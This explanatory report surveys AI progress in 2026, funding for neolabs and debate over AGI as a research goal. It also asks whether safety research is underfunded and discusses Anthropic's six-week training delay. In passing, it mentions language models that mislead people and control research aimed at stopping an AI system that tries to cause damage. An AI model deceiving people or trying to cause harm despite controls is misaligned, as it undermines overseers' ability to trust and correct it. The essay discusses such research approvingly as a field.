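On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, guiding the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on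 the LessWrong forum, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Models also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

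Scores on the ARC tests deserve some caution, because the rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months could partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the tests would become one more score for companies to chase, with extra media attention. Practice of this kind isn't a concern for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had a solution to practise on.

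These results don't answer all of the sceptics' objections. Companies still freeze their models after training, and we can't tell from a proof how many examples a model needed to learn mathematics. But LeCun's objection about the physical world is now somewhat weaker. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is far from reliable, but it is a lot for a kind of model that learned largely from text.

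Scaling's successes also weaken the financial case for alternatives. Suppose they raise the chance that scaling leads to AGI from 70% to 90%. Another route matters only if scaling fails, so raising its chance of success by one percentage point now adds 0.1 points to the overall chance of AGI instead of 0.3. If the next $10 billion spent on scaling still adds 0.1 points, the two are equally good investments.

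### Bigger models or new methods?

Labs got these results partly by changing how they trained models, not just by making them bigger. Sutskever said labs had moved much of their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the result, and training makes the steps behind a good result more likely. He gathered from online posts that labs already used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He was reluctant to call this scaling, because much of the gain could come from using the same chips more productively.

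The software around a model also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by almost 30 points between the two setups. In mathematics, Lean does roughly what Rossi wants from a symbolic component, so supporters of neurosymbolic methods can claim part, but not all, of the credit for the Riemann proof. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October, and only about 45% came with proofs that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The model could evidently write a good deal of new mathematics without supplying a formal proof, although OpenAI may have used a checker to train it.

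Better methods and more chips were both clearly necessary for this progress, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Survey respondents who meant that today's methods needed additions may still be right. Those who expected half the progress to come from symbolic methods seem less likely to be right. Most of the additions were improvements to large language models, made by companies that already had such models and the chips to experiment on them. Much of the money that outsiders count as spending on scaling therefore also pays for exploration, but only of ideas that fit the models the companies already sell.

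### What investors have given the neolabs

Researchers who want to explore further from the dominant approach have increasingly started their own research-first companies, called neolabs. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

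Other counts are much higher because they use a broader definition of neolabs. In *The Rise of the NeoLab*, the investment firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years. Another investor, Leonis Capital, counts 119 companies and $94.3 billion since 2024, including makers of robots and scientific tools, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Both firms invest in such companies, so they have some reason to make the trend look large.

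Even these sums are small beside total AI investment. Private investors put about $700 billion into AI companies between January 2025 and September 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The Economist's $23 billion is about 3% of that, and Leonis's total would be less than 14%. The $23 billion is also about a fifth of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February 2026.

Not all neolabs pursue a different route. Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build an open-source model. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, sells a tool for customizing existing models. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI and has 43 staff, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Investment in these companies does not necessarily fund an alternative to large language models.

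Four neolabs have better claims to be trying something different:

| Neolab | What it wants to change | Money | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models in place of text prediction | $1.03 billion raised | No product; V-JEPA 2 came from Meta |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from far less data, perhaps without today's training procedure | $1.18 billion raised | No product |
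| Core Automation (Jerry Tworek) | Continual learning, and a replacement for the transformer | $500 million to $1 billion sought in early 2026 | Stated aims |
| SSI (Sutskever) | Undisclosed | $8 billion raised, $5 billion of it from NVIDIA | No product; the founder keeps his main ideas secret |

The figure for AMI Labs comes from GeekWire's *The virgin unicorns*. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in its latest round, on top of $180 million in January. Together the two companies have raised about $2.2 billion, or 0.3% of private AI investment over the period. Adding SSI brings the share to about 1.5%, but nobody outside SSI can say how different its approach is. These shares leave out large companies' work on the same ideas. For example, Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build large models that simulate the world.

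### Is money still what holds them back?

The four companies do not look short of money for early research. AMI Labs has raised more than 30 times what Goertzel wanted for a decade. Flapping Airplanes had 11 employees when it raised its first $180 million, or about $16 million per employee.

Jerry Tworek's case shows how an idea that OpenAI may have underfunded can still attract money elsewhere in the market. Tworek led the company's work on o1 and o3, its first models trained to reason at length, and left in January 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) relays a report in Wired that he had struggled to get resources for his next projects and disagreed with the company's chief scientist about direction. Within weeks, investors were reportedly willing to give him at least half a billion dollars. He now plans to develop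 new learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

But few people have his record. Leonis found that investors often value a neolab by who founded it, who is willing to join and how many other investors want to buy shares. Enthusiasm in one round can even become the reason for a higher price in the next. As a result, famous people's ideas get far more money than anybody else's. A specialist in cognitive architectures at a small university can't raise money this way, and Transformer notes that most of the start-ups looking beyond language models work on world models or reinforcement learning. Underfunding is therefore most likely for ideas that come from unknown researchers and would need perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars for a first test.

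Neolabs may even make that kind of work rarer, because they hire people who would otherwise do it in universities. Flapping Airplanes seeks out newcomers who might otherwise have done a doctorate. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist who has raised $50 million for his own neolab, told Mint that fewer people would take academic jobs and that training the next generation might become harder.

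Investors are also taking a large risk. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital told Mint that the vast majority of neolabs would end up with something only slightly better than what exists. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, examined six neolabs, including SSI and AMI Labs, and expects that three will not reach the frontier before the mid to late 2030s. But a neolab could fail to catch up with OpenAI and still show that its method works. Larger companies would then copy the method, which would help the field even though the neolab's investors would do badly.

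Investors in new drugs handle a similar risk by paying in stages, as a drug passes each clinical trial. Leonis points out that neolabs have no such milestones, but some could. Flapping Airplanes, for example, could train several small models on 1% of the usual text and see whether they match ordinary models of the same size, and whether the advantage grows as the models get bigger. A funder who asked for results like these could give small sums to many unknown researchers and larger sums to the few who did well. The funder would also get some evidence of what additional money would achieve, which last year's funding totals can't provide.

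### Does AGI itself take too much?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's main goal, whatever the route to it. They want the field to pursue many specific goals instead, and suggest spreading computing resources more evenly among goals and approaches.

One reason Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give is that people who say they want AGI often want different things. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but the company reportedly agreed with Microsoft that it would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases where luck and incentives decide what a field pursues, and they doubt that goals chosen this way will lead to the most useful research. One of their examples is the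 decades when researchers neglected deep learning, so they share the neolabs' worry about putting everything into one approach.

They also consider the reply that the field only needs a better definition of AGI. They answer that people adopt AGI as a goal largely because they want a single vision for the whole field, which is hard to combine with many goals. They add that words like "intelligence" and "generality" encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

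The AAAI survey gives them some support. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. But few people would oppose an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a person can want both that and AGI.

Their case is weaker as an argument about money. Most AI researchers already work on specific problems such as medical imaging, and the investors behind OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not fund cheaper medical scans if they lost interest in AGI. General models have also turned out to be useful for some specific goals. A model built for general use helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had wanted to prove for more than 160 years.

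The complaint is stronger when the money could be spent on something else. A government that lends computers to universities has to choose between applicants, and chips it assigns to a small copy of a frontier lab's project can't be used for research on, say, crop disease. Companies will pay for the frontier project anyway, so public money probably does more good when it funds the crop research.

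## Is too little spent on safety research compared with building AGI?

Too little is probably spent on safety research compared with building AGI, although the imbalance is smaller than the usual comparisons suggest, and hiring alone would not correct it if AGI is only a year or two away. Safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to limit the damage when they don't. Unlike the complaints about slow progress or neglected routes to AGI, this one is about whether researchers learn how to make AGI safe before they learn how to build it. If they learn how to build it first, faster progress does harm.

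### Which discovery comes first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general principle "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival. He thought it was probably impossible to permanently prevent a technology that is feasible and profitable. But people can influence how fast particular technologies arrive, and therefore their order. Bostrom concluded that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, drugs and sensors to come before new biological weapons. An advance that helps attack and defence equally leaves the danger roughly unchanged.

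In AI, the dangerous technology and the protection against it are harder to separate than in some other fields. Nobody in 2002 could study how today's language models mislead people, because those models didn't exist. Some safety research can't be done until the systems it studies are built, so funders can't pay for all of it in advance. But they can fund the research that is already possible, and companies can give researchers longer to study each model before building the next one.

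### How big is the safety field?

Estimates depend on what counts as safety research, which has no accepted definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, therefore wrote its own and trained a program to find matching articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes this definition as very broad, covering nearly everything people link to AI safety or security. The other two counts in the table use narrower definitions.

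| Measure | Latest figure | What counts as safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical researchers | About 600 in 2025, up from 300 in 2022 | Work at about 70 organizations, including teams at AI companies that do safety research full time |
| Share of all AI articles | About 2%, with data to 2023 | ETO's broad definition |
| Share of papers at three leading machine learning conferences | 6.1% in 2025; 8.3% in 2026, with one conference still to come | Safety of advanced AI and AI with the wrong aims; fairness and factual accuracy are separate categories |

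The headcount is based on educated guesses from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Another 500 people worked on AI policy and other non-technical safety questions in 2025, bringing the total to about 1,100. The count leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety, and it probably misses many university researchers. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available had a visible link to a known safety organization or funder.

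The conference figures come from running a language model on the title and abstract of every accepted paper. Safety papers made up only 0.3% in 2019 and 1.5% in 2023, so most of the growth is recent. ETO's estimate of 2% covers all AI research, including thousands of applied papers that would never appear at these conferences, so comparing it with the conference figures doesn't show that safety's share of AI research has quadrupled.

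Money for safety is also growing fast. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety group, is funded by a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI secured that amount in commitments in 2025. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and its reported total rose by another $177 million in the first half of 2026. Leading AI developers have contributed less through their joint fund with philanthropists, which had just over $10 million according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

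These sums are small next to the roughly $22 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spent on compute for research and customers in 2025. Longview's $60 million is about 0.3% of that. But the comparison leaves out what the companies spend on their own safety teams, which they don't report separately.

Governments could add substantially to safety spending. A draft American bill from June 2026 would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Most of this would presumably pay for testing and standards rather than research grants.

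Much larger private donations may follow. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledge covers every kind of charity, but even 1% of it would give safety research $1.1 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) worries that safety funders depend heavily on the value of AI companies. A crash could cut safety budgets, though it would probably slow the development of AGI too.

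### What would 100 more people achieve?

Advocates of safety research often argue that because the field is small, each new researcher adds proportionally more to it. Adding 100 people raises the total effort by 10% in a field of 1,000, but by only 0.1% in a field of 100,000.

The economists' model of research turns these percentages into time. Suppose that the exponent λ is 0.5, so that a project's length falls with the square root of the number of people. A ten-year project in the smaller field would then take

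10 ÷ √1.1 ≈ 9.5 years,

a saving of between five and six months. The same 100 people would shorten a ten-year project in the larger field by about two days. If safe methods were ten years away and AGI nine years and eight months away, hiring them for safety research would reverse the order.

However, the ratio of 1 to 100 exaggerates the advantage of adding people to safety research. Only a very broad count of AI researchers reaches a figure like 100,000, while OpenAI and Anthropic together probably employ between 1,000 and 3,500 people. Adding 100 people to those companies would raise their headcount by 3% to 10%, while adding 100 to the 600 technical safety researchers would raise their number by 17%, which is about two to six times as large an increase.

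This calculation assumes that safety researchers can work in parallel. That is plausible for testing models, where one team can look for dangerous knowledge of biology while another looks for deception. It is less plausible if safety depends on a few deep ideas that have to be discovered one after another. In that case λ would be close to zero, and the 100 recruits would save hardly any time.

New researchers also need good supervisors, who are harder to find than applicants. Safety fellowships expect to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as worked in the whole field in 2025. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many leave places unfilled. More money for beginners may therefore achieve little unless it also attracts experienced researchers to teach them or creates jobs for them afterwards.

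Limited access to models also holds back safety research. Outsiders can run many experiments on models that anyone may download, but not on a company's unreleased system or its training procedure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and its sequel, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that companies should give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic has begun to do so. If other companies followed, the same number of safety researchers could learn much more.

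The calculation also depends on how close AGI is. Suppose that developing safe methods would take ten years at the present rate and building AGI would take two. To finish by then, safety researchers would have to work five times as fast. At a λ of 0.5, that takes 25 times as many people, which is more than any funder could find and train in time.

AI systems might do some of the safety research, and companies plan to use them that way. But AI agents do best at work that a computer can check. A computer can easily check whether a change makes training faster, while people still disagree about how to measure whether a model is honest. AI may therefore speed up building AGI more than safety research.

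### Does safety research also speed up AGI?

Safety research can make models more useful, and so bring AGI closer. The standard example is training from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described an early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, which brought customers and a great deal of investment into the field.

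It is hard to say how much sooner this happened because of safety researchers. A company trying to sell a chatbot would have had an obvious reason to train it on customers' preferences, so somebody would probably have developed a similar method anyway.

Safety research isn't necessarily self-defeating if it also speeds up AGI. If a project brings safe methods forward by six months and AGI by two, the methods still arrive four months earlier relative to AGI. The project does harm only if it speeds up AGI more than it speeds up safe methods. Funders can also choose projects that contribute less to AGI. A test for dangerous abilities gives a company little help in building a stronger model, while a method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably may help a lot.

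### Would companies pay for it anyway?

Companies have their own reasons to fund safety research. A business won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent might delete them. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety attracts recruits. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, donations to safety research may partly replace money that companies would have spent.

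But customers pay mainly to avoid failures that would hurt them. A company has much less reason to pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people, particularly if the work would delay a product. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. OpenAI also released Astra after outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. Philanthropists and governments therefore do the most good when they pay for work that no customer would ask for.

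The companies' publications are a poor guide to how much safety research they do. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety's share had fallen steadily at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. However, the analysis left out the separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research. Readers also pointed out that companies are often willing to publish safety work but rarely publish methods that make their best models stronger. Safety's share of publications could therefore rise without any researchers moving to safety work.

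More researchers or papers would not help much if they addressed the wrong problems. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Only nine were about control, which means preventing an AI system from causing damage even if it tries to. Safety researchers publish much of their work as reports and blog posts, so these counts don't show that control is neglected. But a funder would learn more by finding out which safety problems have nobody competent working on them than by measuring the size of the field.

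### Slowing down instead

If safety research can't go fast enough, the alternative is to slow AGI development, which would also delay its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still concluded in his September essay that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

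He still rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would build AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an agreement between the two countries is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

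The two sides disagree mainly about how far away adequate safety methods are. If the methods are a year away, a modest slowdown by American companies could allow enough time, and extra safety researchers could make that year more productive. If they are ten years away, neither extra hiring nor a delay of a few months will help much without an international agreement. Money can also help secure an agreement by paying for negotiators or for research on how each country could check that the other was complying.

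### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (how well it behaves as people intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

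Outsiders cannot check the original date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and that the company kept releasing products. The blog does accept that something was really delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is small because Anthropic postponed one training run and not its research. Its staff can keep running smaller experiments, with help from the models they already have, and use what they learn in January. What the company loses is mostly the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Suppose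 that the new model would make research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days then costs

42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of progress.

The 6% figure is illustrative, and the loss would be larger if dangerous capabilities depended on this training run. Even then, other companies might develop those capabilities first.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, because a company can lose much of its lead over a rival with hardly any change in when somebody builds a dangerous system.

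Anthropic is also testing a rule that may slow progress more. For 14 days after it finishes training a new frontier model, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule interrupts the loop in which better AI helps to build better AI, and it does so again with each new model. The AI Futures Project's estimates reflect this:

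| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Even the longer wait is far less than the years that Lifland thinks necessary.

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model could still be worthwhile if the company uses the time well. In recent months it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If all of them did technical safety research, they would add at least a fifth to the 600 people who did it full time in 2025, and they would no longer be making models more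 capable. Some will work on security instead, and someone who specializes in making training faster may need months to become useful in a new subject. Even so, the transfers probably affect which discoveries come first more than the delay does.
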